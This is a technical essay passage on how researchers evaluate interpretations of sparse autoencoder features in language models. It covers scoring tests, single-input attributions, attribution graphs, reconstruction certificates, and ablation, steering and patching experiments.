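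EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models and tools, uses two tests that need less compute. In one, called detection, a language model reads a feature's label and five texts, then picks out the texts that activate the feature. The five are a random mix of texts that activate the feature and texts that don't. The activating texts come from different deciles of the feature's activations. Each decile holds a tenth of the activations, so weak ones appear in the test in proportion to how common they are.

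Detection needs fewer tokens and fewer worked examples in the prompt than simulation, and EleutherAI reports that smaller and faster models can do it reliably. This makes it realistic to score the labels of millions of features. But a correct answer shows only that the label picks out the right text, not that it picks out the right token or predicts how strongly the feature fires.

Fuzzing recovers some of that information. The test is similar, but each text has markers around certain tokens, and the language model has to identify the texts in which the marked tokens activate the feature.

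The three tests can give different results for the invented "the" feature with the label "writing about machine learning". For detection, suppose the language model sees the machine-learning snippet and the one about the dog. For fuzzing, suppose it sees the machine-learning snippet twice, once with both occurrences of "the" marked and once with "network" marked. For simulation, the label leads it to predict 5 for every token in the machine-learning snippet and 0 for every token in the one about the dog.

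| Label (invented example) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" in writing about machine learning | 0.998 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| the word "the" | 0.66 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| writing about machine learning | 0.35 | 2 of 2 | no better than guessing |

The label "the word 'the'" passes fuzzing but fails detection, because the dog snippet also contains "the". If the snippet hadn't contained that word, the label would have passed detection too. The label "writing about machine learning" passes detection, but it doesn't indicate that the feature activates on "the" rather than "network". Only the full label does well on all three tests. A score of "90% interpretable" therefore means little without knowing which test produced it and what the non-activating texts were.

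### Specificity ratings for Claude 3 Sonnet

All of the 2023 results came from a model with one layer, so it was an open question whether features in a production model would look as clean. Templeton and colleagues approached this by rating specificity directly. They proposed an interpretation for a feature, collected roughly 1,000 of its activations, and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate each one:

| Rating | Meaning |
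|---|---|
| 0 | The feature is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is only vaguely related, or related to text further away |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to text nearby |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

Opus rated text that activated four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, famous monuments and transport infrastructure. For each feature, it rated the text behind strong activations as highly consistent with the interpretation, and the ratings fell as the activations got weaker. The transport feature, for example, responded strongly to trains, ferries and tunnels, and weakly to repair instructions that mention through-holes.

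These ratings cover many more firings than a top-20 list, including weak ones, and the researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. But they chose the four features for having straightforward interpretations. A text can also get a 1 for a vague connection, so only the share of 3s is close to a strict measure of specificity.

For broader evidence, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 randomly chosen neurons. They used the 2023 simulation method, with Claude 3 Opus writing the labels and predicting the activations. The features scored significantly higher on average. Random features also scored higher than neurons from the preceding layer on the specificity scale. So the result of the 2023 comparison holds in a much larger model, on random samples.

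The comparison would matter less if the features were copies of neurons. The researchers took a random subset of features from the million-feature dictionary and searched all earlier layers for the neuron most similar to each. For 82% of the features, the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When they inspected some of the best matches by hand, the feature and the neuron had almost nothing in common. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* disputes the conclusion that features have no strongly correlated neuron, and describes the correlations as remarkably high. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as high. A neuron with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance in a feature's activations, but the other 18% of features had a best match with a correlation above 0.3.

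The ratings start from text on which the feature fired, so they can't measure sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues said they had struggled to measure it rigorously at scale, because it is hard to generate texts about a concept without bias. In one basic check, they ran the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every example. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one feature, tested on sentences about as central to its concept as text can be.

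### Comparing whole dictionaries

Pooled numbers also let researchers compare one dictionary with another, which no collection of individual cases can do. One such number is the share of a layer's contribution that the dictionary recovers:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The $L$ terms are the language model's average prediction loss when the layer's activations are set to zero, when the reconstruction replaces them, and when the model is unchanged. If these losses were 4.00, 3.21 and 3.00, the dictionary would recover 79% of the loss, as A/1 did. The largest dictionary Bricken and colleagues trained, which had 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

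The researchers advised taking these percentages with "a significant grain of salt". They expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point needs more features than the last. Going from 79% to 94.5% took 32 times as many features. The percentage also includes contributions from features that nobody can interpret and from weak firings that don't fit the interpretation. Deleting the layer may also be an especially bad baseline, which would make any replacement look good. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a new model with a much smaller layer.

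They also suggested a better measure, which involves replacing each feature's real activations with the ones a language model predicts from its label, then checking how much of the loss is preserved. That would test the labels and the dictionary together. They estimated that it would cost $12,500 or more per passage, and they didn't attempt it.

For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues mostly used the training loss to choose between settings. Dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features and fewer dead ones, as long as the sparsity penalty was reasonable, but they had little confidence that the loss was the best measure. A comparison between dictionaries can also depend on whether one counts all features or only live ones. The 34-million-feature dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest, but about 65% of its features were dead, compared with 2% in the smallest,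 so it has about 11 times as many live features.

### From the typical feature to a particular one

If all of these measurements are sound, they support the claim that a short description can usually capture the firing pattern of a randomly chosen live feature, at least when it fires strongly, and that features do much better than neurons in this respect. This is the right kind of evidence for deciding whether sparse autoencoders are worth using, or which of two training methods to prefer, and a dozen detailed case studies couldn't replace it.

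The share of features rated interpretable in a random sample doesn't necessarily hold for the features active on a particular text. A random sample gives every feature the same chance of selection, but a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 is 1,000 times as likely to be active on a given token as one that fires on one in a million. If half the features in a dictionary fired at the higher rate and were uninterpretable, and the other half fired at the lower rate and were perfectly clear, a random sample would find that about 50% were interpretable. On an actual sentence, though, about 999 out of every 1,000 firings would come from uninterpretable features. Real dictionaries are surely not this extreme, and Bricken suspects that features that fire more often are actually more interpretable. But we can't tell from the ratings alone, because they weight every feature equally.

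The ratings also don't show how much a feature contributes to the model's prediction of the next word, because they measure only how well its activations match a description. Loss recovered does measure an effect on the model's predictions, but only for all the features together.

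## The case for reading features on individual inputs

Explaining why a model refused a harmless request or named the wrong capital city requires finding out which features were active on that input and which of them changed the output. Averages over many inputs can hide these effects. For example, if a feature raises the score for a refusal by 2 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes the score on every prompt.

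The case for starting from the input rests largely on worked examples. One of the most thorough is Bricken and colleagues' study of an Arabic feature.

### The Arabic feature, step by step

The feature, A/1/3450, fires on text in Arabic script, which includes Farsi and Urdu. Anyone who opens its browser page sees snippets of Arabic and can guess the label. To test that guess, the researchers had to know where the script occurs without relying on the feature. They built a detector that gives each token $s$ the score

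$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

where $P(s)$ is how common the token is in all text and $P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})$ is how common it is in Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of all tokens, so a token that occurs nowhere else is about 770 times as common in Arabic text as it is overall. Its score is ln 770, or about 6.6.

By the detector's classifications, 81% of the feature's firings are on Arabic text, but the share is 25% at the weakest activations and 98% above 5. Someone studying one text therefore learns more from the feature's activation on that text than from the overall 81%. The browser page shows activations, but calculating these shares requires a detector.

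The browser page also doesn't show the misses, where the feature fails to activate on Arabic text. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the detector, but both misses and false alarms lower that number. If the activation and the detector were both on/off signals, the correlation would be roughly the square root of the product of specificity and sensitivity, so a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. Real activations are graded, so this estimate is rough at best, but it suggests that the feature misses quite a lot of Arabic.

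Individual texts show that the Arabic feature A/1/3450 misses tokens in a pattern, and that other features fire on the tokens it misses. Some misses are on the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature, A/1/3134, fires instead. Others occur because the language model splits some Arabic characters into two tokens. A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last token of such a character, while a third feature, A/1/3399, fires on the first.

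Sometimes a feature and a detector disagree because the detector is wrong. Bricken and colleagues also studied a feature for DNA sequences, whose activation had a correlation of 0.8 with a DNA detector. Many of its weaker activations were on text that the detector didn't count as DNA. But the detector misses sequences that contain spaces, punctuation or missing letters, and the feature picks these up. Someone who looked only at the correlation would have attributed the mismatch to the feature.

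Ablating the Arabic feature made Arabic tokens less likely, which is evidence that the model uses it. This model has only one layer, so a feature's activation on one token can affect only the prediction of the next. Each change in probability therefore comes from a single activation. In a deeper model, later layers move information between tokens, so removing a feature from a whole passage wouldn't show which activation mattered.

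Finally, the researchers looked for the same feature in their second copy of the language model and found B/1/1334, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of A/1/3450. It was, if anything, more specific at weak activations. The match makes it unlikely that the Arabic feature is an accident of one training run. However, the correlation is itself a pooled statistic, computed over 41 million tokens. Since both models learned from the same text, the match also can't rule out that both features merely reflect that text. The ablation does provide evidence on that question.

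### Inputs written to separate two labels

Most concepts don't have a detector as simple as a list of Arabic characters. For these concepts, researchers can write inputs on which two candidate labels lead to different predictions.

Templeton and colleagues used individual inputs to test labels for a feature from Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on a Python variable misspelled as "rihgt". That example fits several labels, including "Python", "typos" and "typos in code". The feature also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, which ruled out "Python". It did not fire on "turn rihgt" in an English request for directions, which ruled out "typos". It then fired on a division by zero, where nothing was misspelled, so "typos in code" was too narrow. The researchers settled on "errors in code", which also fitted the examples from their dataset.

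Another feature was tested on short programs in which a function called "bar" either added or multiplied. The feature fired on "bar" only when the function added, either directly or by calling a second function that added. The word "bar" was the same in every program, so a label that mentioned only the word could not explain why the feature fired in some programs and not others.

These tests need only a handful of inputs because a single input can rule out a label. They can't show how often a feature fires for reasons its label doesn't cover, and they depend on the researcher thinking of the right alternative explanation. Templeton and colleagues say they haven't established that the error feature covers every kind of code error, and they suspect that many other features also represent code errors.

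### The most active features and the most important ones

Templeton and colleagues also asked which features affect the next word of a particular prompt. They gave the model the text *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels* and compared the scores for "sad" and "happy". A feature's attribution for this choice is

$$a_i = f_i\; d_i^{\top}\, \nabla_{x}\big(\ell_{\text{sad}} - \ell_{\text{happy}}\big)$$

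Here $f_i$ is the feature's activation on one token, $d_i$ is its direction, and $\ell$ is the model's score for a word. The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how the difference between the two scores changes when the activation vector changes slightly. If a feature has activation 4 and each unit along its direction adds 0.3 to the difference, its attribution is 1.2. A feature with activation 10 that adds only 0.01 per unit has an attribution of 0.1, even though its activation is higher.

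Attribution takes little compute because it needs no separate run for each feature, but it assumes that effects are linear. The researchers therefore also ablated every active feature, one token at a time. The two measures had a correlation of 0.8.

The two most important features by either measure were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The feature for wanting to be alone was also the most active, excluding several that fire on the marker at the start of the text. The next most active feature responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be", and the one after that to the word "alone". Both accurately describe the prompt but do little to explain why the model would say "sad".

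The difference was larger on a prompt that asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features with the largest ablation effects on the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When features were ranked by activation, the Lakers feature was only 70th and the California feature 97th. Eight of the ten features with the largest attributions were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, which is not surprising because attribution is an estimate of the ablation effect. Only three of the ten most active features were among them, and this result is more useful because browsers and search tools usually rank features by activation.

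The top features might just have been those related to basketball. To check, the researchers asked instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the expected answer starts with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers features again ranked highest, followed by features for rivalries and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if the model uses them only to find the state.

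Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison words, the method sometimes found features broadly related to trivia questions or geography. On some other prompts, the top features mostly reflected the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between. The researchers suspect that in those cases the relevant computation happens before or after the one layer they studied.

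### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic addressed the single-layer problem with attribution graphs, which map how features across all layers affect one another on one prompt. The method, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, uses transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a transcoder learns to imitate what one of the model's blocks of neurons does to its input, instead of rebuilding activations. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer and every later one.

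Building a graph takes four steps:

1. Run the prompt through the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and the factors by which it rescales its activations.
2. Replace the blocks of neurons with the transcoder. At each layer and token, add back the difference between the true output and the transcoder's version.
3. Hold the recorded patterns and factors fixed. The effect of one active feature on another is now linear, and its size is $A_{s \to t} = f_s\, d_s^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, e_t$. Here $f_s$ is the first feature's activation, $d_s$ is the direction it writes, $J_{s \to t}$ describes how the fixed model carries that direction forward, and $e_t$ is the direction the second feature reads.
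4. Have people remove the weak links, group related features and interpret what remains.

Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and two other groups have since replicated and extended the work, and Neuronpedia hosts their results.

According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a graph matches the original model exactly on its prompt only because added corrections absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. The transcoder version does much worse when it runs without using anything from the original model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that its top prediction then agrees with the original model's on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile.

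The corrections have no interpretation, so a reader can't follow the part of the computation that passes through them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measured the size of that part on 100 prompts for four transcoder designs. In the best design, 61.7% of the input tokens' influence on the answer passed only through features, and the other 38% passed through at least one correction. The graphs also treat the attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

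Anthropic's researchers say that the graphs give them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the examples they highlight are successes. That's a respectable rate for a new method, but someone who needs an explanation of one particular output usually won't get one.

### A test of single-input attributions against averages

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) directly compared evidence from single inputs with averages. They used GPT-2 Small, a small, older language model, with a dictionary of 32,768 features and one-sentence film reviews.

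They first trained a classifier, called a probe, to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the feature activations on the last token. They then used SHAP, a method from game theory, to divide each of the probe's verdicts among the features. For a linear probe, feature $j$'s share of the verdict on sentence $x$ is

$$\phi_j(x) = w_j\,\big(f_j(x) - \bar f_j\big)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $f_j(x)$ is the feature's activation and $\bar f_j$ is its mean activation over 100 background reviews. The averaged attribution is the mean of $\phi_j(x)$ over 2,000 other reviews. The researchers repeated everything with a probe that was a small neural network.

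For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest attributions on that sentence and the 20 with the largest averaged attributions. They ablated each feature and measured how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. Then they calculated how well each kind of attribution ranked the features by the size of this change and by its direction. In the table, 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship.

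| Probe and features compared | Size, single sentence | Size, averaged | Direction, single sentence | Direction, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Linear, active only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network, all | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Neural network, active only | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

When all features were included, single-sentence attributions ranked effects by size better than the averages did, and this held in every sentence. But features with high averages are often inactive in a given sentence, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. Much of the advantage could therefore come from identifying which features are active. When the researchers compared only active features, the advantage disappeared for the linear probe, and the averages did better for the neural network.

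Single-sentence attributions still did better on direction, in 88% of sentences for the linear probe and 92% for the neural network. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction.

This conclusion is probably too broad. For the linear probe, the averaged attribution equals $w_j$ times the difference between the feature's mean activation over the 2,000 reviews and its mean over the 100 background reviews. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero, and its sign depends mostly on which reviews were sampled as background. All 100 test sentences share the same averaged ranking, so one unrepresentative background sample could distort the average for all of them.

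A separate test in the paper, which used steering and averaged effects on 116 features, supports the same conclusion. The probe's plain weight $w_j$, also a single number per feature with no information about individual sentences, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect, compared with −0.05 for averaged SHAP. So a summary can carry information about direction if positive and negative values don't cancel out in it.

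The single-sentence correlations are also weak in absolute terms. This may be because both kinds of attribution explain the probe's output, while the ablations measure GPT-2's behaviour. It may also be because the attributions cover only the last token, while the researchers ablated each feature at every token.

The researchers also tested the attributions on known changes. They added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences and checked whether the attributions identified the features whose activations had moved. Both single-sentence and averaged attributions ranked a feature that had moved above a random one about 79% of the time. When the researchers instead deleted a sentence's only emotional word, the figures fell to 52% for single-sentence attributions and 51% for averages, barely better than guessing. Reading features on one input therefore seems to explain the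 effect of a word's presence better than the effect of its absence.

### When the reconstruction can stand in for the model

Anyone who explains an output through a dictionary's features also assumes that the autoencoder's reconstruction preserves what the model needed. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a certificate for this assumption. They replace one layer's activations with the reconstruction and bound the original model's average loss on new text:

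$$R(M) \;\le\; \hat R_{\text{rec}} + \hat\varepsilon + \Delta\,\hat\eta + \text{sampling margin}$$

$\hat R_{\text{rec}}$ is the measured loss with the reconstruction in place. $\hat\varepsilon$ is the average absolute difference between that loss and the original model's. $\hat\eta$ is the share of test texts that need a feature the researchers didn't see in a calibration sample, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B. The margin shrinks as the number of test texts grows. The certificate passes if the right-hand side is below the loss from assigning every token equal probability.

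Measuring the model's loss directly would give a tighter bound, but computing the bound from the reconstruction is useful because the bound becomes loose if the reconstruction is poor. With 10,000 test texts, all three models passed, with bounds of 8.3 bits for GPT-2 Small, 7.7 for Gemma-2B and 7.9 for Llama-3-8B, compared with between 15.6 and 18 bits for guessing.

For Llama-3-8B, the result depended heavily on the layer. The last column of the table gives the bound with unlimited test data, which has to be below 16.97 bits to pass:

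| Layer | Loss with reconstruction | Average difference in loss | Same top prediction as the model | Bound with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

At layer 30, for example, the bound is 6.21 + 0.92, plus a small term for unseen features. Results in the early layers are so poor that the setup may be partly responsible, because the researchers kept only the 64 largest feature activations on each token, whether or not the autoencoder was trained to work that way. Results for GPT-2 Small varied much less between layers.

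The certificate scores a whole dictionary, and it is lenient. Layer 20 can pass even though its reconstruction changes the model's top prediction nearly two times out of three, and at layer 30 the reconstruction still changes it about one time in three. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the reconstruction is faithful on a given prompt.

Two of the paper's prompts show how much the reconstruction's effect on predictions can vary within a layer. In one, the model has to complete the conclusion that a violinist called Mira "is not completely" something. It predicts "silent" whether or not the layer-24 reconstruction is used, with almost the same probability. On a similar puzzle about an enzyme, the model predicts the start of "insoluble", but with the reconstruction it predicts "a". Yet one of the most active features on this prompt promotes "soluble" and "dissolve", so someone reading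 the features would probably have found them convincing. Running the prompt once with the reconstruction and comparing the predictions would reveal the problem.

### Chosen cases, small samples and single prompts

Single-input evidence is open to selection bias because researchers choose the cases. The Arabic feature was cherry-picked, and most of the Claude examples above are also ones that worked. This matters less when the aim is to explain a particular refusal, because the refusal determines the prompt. But the researcher still chooses which words to compare and which features to mention, and on the Bryant prompt the choice of comparison word changed the result.

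Choosing prompts by fixed rules prevents hand-picking. *Cross-Layer TopK* chose 100 prompts in which the model predicted the next token correctly, the token was rare and had not yet appeared in the prompt, and the prediction was not too easy. But these rules also exclude every wrong answer, and people often most want wrong answers explained.

Sample sizes are small because scoring one graph requires calculating attributions for every active feature at every token. The paper therefore describes 100 prompts as a substantial evaluation. An ablation measures what happens on a particular prompt when the feature is missing, and repeating it on that prompt would give the same result, so a small sample doesn't weaken a claim about that prompt. Sample size becomes a problem when someone concludes from a few prompts that the feature usually matters.

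An explanation that holds for one prompt may also be too narrow to be useful. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the model behind an attribution graph behaves like the original only on the given input, because its corrections are specific to that input. The best way to address this is to use the explanation to predict the model's behavior on another prompt, as Templeton and colleagues did when they asked about the rival team. If the model identifies the state before it names the capital, the California feature should also affect the answer when the prompt asks for that state's largest city. Each successful prediction makes it less likely that the explanation fits only the first prompt.

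A harder objection to answer is that readings of single inputs rely on feature labels that come from summaries of many inputs. The Bryant prompt never mentions California. The only reason to call one of its active features "California" is that the feature fires on other texts about the state, where it fires most strongly on what follows the name rather than on the name itself. If that label were wrong, the ablation result would still hold, but we could no longer explain it by saying that the model identifies the state before producing the name of its capital.

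## The case for interventions as the decisive test

People who hold the third view think interventions should decide whether a feature matters, because ablation results don't depend on labels. They use summaries and readings of single inputs to find features worth testing.

### Effects as independent evidence

Bricken and colleagues use a feature's effects on the model's output as an independent check on its interpretation, because the autoencoder's training never used those effects. For example, a researcher guesses from the activating text that a feature represents Arabic script, predicts that it makes Arabic tokens more likely, and intervenes on the feature to test the prediction.

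The Arabic feature passed this test when the researchers ablated it. They also fixed the feature at its highest observed activation while the model continued a list of the numbers from 1 to 10, and they report that the continuations fitted the feature's label too.

The independence is only partial, though. The model also uses the activations that Arabic text produces to predict more Arabic, so many directions that separate Arabic from other text might promote Arabic tokens to some extent. A sensible effect is good evidence that the direction carries information the model uses, but weaker evidence that the model treats this particular direction as a unit.

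### What each method changes

Most ways of editing a single feature fit one formula:

$$x' = x + (c - f_i)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i$ and $d_i$ are again the feature's activation and direction, and $c$ is the activation the researcher wants it to have. The methods differ in how they choose $c$:

| Method | Value of $c$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | Does the output depend on the feature being active here? |
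| Mean-ablation | The feature's average over a set of prompts | Does the output depend on how this prompt differs from the average one? |
| Steering | A value the researcher picks, often a high one | Can the feature push the output towards the concept? |
| Patching between prompts | The feature's activation on another prompt | Does the feature carry the difference between the two prompts? |
| Gradient attribution | No edit, only an estimate from the gradient | Roughly how much would zero-ablation change the output? |

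The researcher then compares the model's outputs with and without the edit, usually the score of a particular next token or, for steering, the generated text.

Suppose a feature's activation is 4 on some token, 3 on average over similar prompts and 6 on another prompt, and each unit adds 0.5 to the score of the next word. Zero-ablation lowers the score by 2, mean-ablation lowers it by 0.5, and patching in the value from the other prompt raises it by 1. All three correctly measure the same feature, so an effect size means little without the reference value.

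A sparse feature is normally zero, so zero-ablation is a fairly mild edit. But a whole layer's output may never be zero, and setting it to zero may make the model fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Mean-ablation reduces that risk.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) steers by adding a fixed multiple of the feature's direction to the activation vector. Steering can also be done by clamping, which sets the feature to a fixed activation regardless of its previous value. If the feature's activation on a token is already 4, adding 10 raises it to 14, while clamping to 10 sets it to 10.

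### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example is Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature. They clamped it to ten times its highest observed activation at every token, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. They had labelled the feature using texts where it was active, then tested it on prompts where it was inactive, so the result supports the label beyond the texts used to choose it.

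Their tests of the code error feature were more specific. When they clamped it to a high value on a program without bugs, the model made up an error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on a program with a bug made the model predict the output the program would have produced without the bug. When they also added an extra prompt marker at the end, the model rewrote the code correctly, though they say this result depends on the details of the prompt.

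They also compared features with steering vectors, each calculated as the average activation on a few texts with a concept minus the average on a few texts without it. The two methods worked about equally well for two of the seven concepts tested, and only the feature worked for the other five. But the researchers chose these concepts because feature steering had already succeeded on them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies in which sparse autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines. Even if a feature is good for changing a behaviour, it may not accurately describe how the model normally produces that behaviour.

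The size of the edits is a more serious problem. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating one token endlessly. The bridge result shows the direction's effect at ten times its normal maximum, but not its effect when someone merely mentions San Francisco.

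The researchers suspect that large values are necessary because each intervention changes only one feature, whereas several related features are normally active together. That's plausible, but a large value could also trigger behaviour that the feature never causes on ordinary text. One way to tell is to start with small changes within the observed range and see whether the effect appears there and grows steadily. Another is ablation, which *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) prefers because it "has no strength to tune".

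### Well-scored labels and causal roles

An early study gives the third view some of its strongest support, although it tested neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 neurons whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. On new test sentences, the neurons fired on only 64% of the words or phrases that matched their labels. When they fired, the text matched the label only 50% of the time.

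A label with such errors can still score highly because of how the scoring sample is drawn. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score comes from ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The mistake shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%.

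Huang and colleagues then tested the neurons' causal roles by patching their values from one prompt into another. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They built tasks like this around numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. For each task, they patched a growing share of the neurons, starting with those whose labels for the concept scored best.

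On most tasks, these neurons changed the answers about as often as neurons chosen at random. Numbers were the only exception, and even there, choosing neurons by their labels worked much less well than a third method, which picked neurons whose activations rose on the relevant words and stayed low on the others. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that this method ranked highest accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

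So the study is stronger evidence against the labels than against observation in general, because the best predictor of causal effects was itself a record of when neurons fire. The study also found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. We would expect this result from superposition, and it doesn't settle how well labels for sparse autoencoder features would perform.

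### Sufficiency, necessity and control

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used interventions to evaluate sparse autoencoders on a task that researchers already understood well. GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three facts determine a prompt's answer: the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the two first appear.

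Because these facts are known, the researchers could build a reference dictionary by hand. For example, its direction for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true minus the average over all prompts. They then compared the reference with ordinary autoencoders in three tests.

The first test covers the dictionary as a whole. To measure sufficiency, they replaced the activations $x$ with the reconstructions $\hat{x}$ and checked whether the model could still do the task. To measure necessity, they removed the reconstruction and kept everything else:

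$$x' = \bar{x} + (x - \hat{x})$$

where $\bar{x}$ stands for the average reconstruction. If the dictionary captures what the task needs, this should do as much damage as replacing the activations with their average. A dictionary could pass the sufficiency test and fail this one if the leftover part $x - \hat{x}$ held a second copy of the same information.

The second test measures control. To change "Mary" to another name, the researchers removed a few features and added a few from a prompt with the new name. They then checked whether the model's answer matched the one it gave after a full swap of the activations. This test doesn't use labels, so a dictionary can pass it with features that nobody understands. The third test checks whether features with good interpretations are also the ones that matter.

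| Dictionary | Preserving the task | Changing a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Good | Over 80% agreement with the full swap, by replacing one feature |
| Autoencoder trained on the task's prompts | Clearly worse, but usable | Works for name order and slightly for the other name, with up to six changes |
| Autoencoder trained on general web text | Worse again | Often takes 32 or more changes, sometimes discarding nearly the whole reconstruction |

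The table leaves out edits to the repeated name, since the model's answer often agreed with the full swap even without an edit.

A random baseline makes the result in the last row look worse. The researchers trained another autoencoder on the task's prompts but kept its directions fixed at their random starting values. It did much worse than the ordinary autoencoder trained on those prompts, so the control test can detect useful learning. But it did about as well as the autoencoder trained on general text, the kind researchers normally use.

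The third test was more encouraging. For autoencoders trained on the task's prompts, keeping the features with clear interpretations preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them destroyed much of it. Interpretations based on when a feature fires did identify features that affected the model's performance.

Makelov and colleagues note that they used one task and one model and didn't tune their autoencoders exhaustively. Their tests also favour dictionaries that divide the task the way a person would. Newer designs might well do better, but a newer comparison raises a different doubt. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on larger models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.73 on a standard test of precise edits, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

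Random directions did badly in one control and random parts did fine in the other, but the models and tests were different, so the results may not conflict. Together they show that the value of an intervention test depends on whether it can distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. A successful edit shows that the edit changed the output, but not that training found the units the model uses.

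### Patching that opens a dormant pathway

An edit can even have exactly the predicted effect through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrated this for patching along a direction. Let $a$ and $b$ be a layer's activations on prompts A and B, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B gives

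$$b' = b + (v^{\top} a - v^{\top} b)\, v$$

Patching along a direction can change a model's answer even when the unedited model doesn't use that direction to distinguish the prompts. Suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but later layers ignore it. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. Patching from A into B along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, changes B's activation from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, which changes the answer. The diagonal then seems to carry the difference between the prompts, although the only number that differs between them has no effect on the answer. Copying A's whole activation, $(1, 0)$, into B would have left the answer unchanged.

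The researchers call a direction "dormant" if it is like the second number. They found a real example in GPT-2 Small, on the same task with names. They trained two directions, one inside a block of neurons in layer 8 and one in the residual stream, the running total of all earlier layers' outputs. Each was trained so that patching along it would make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. A successful patch makes the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

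| What the researchers patched | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching along one direction in the block nearly halved the model's preference, while patching the entire block slightly strengthened it. If the block carried the order of the names, the full patch should have worked too. Most of the effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. That part should have been irrelevant, but it supplied the difference that activated the direction's dormant part. In the residual stream, both patches worked, and further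 experiments supported the view that the direction there represents the order of the names.

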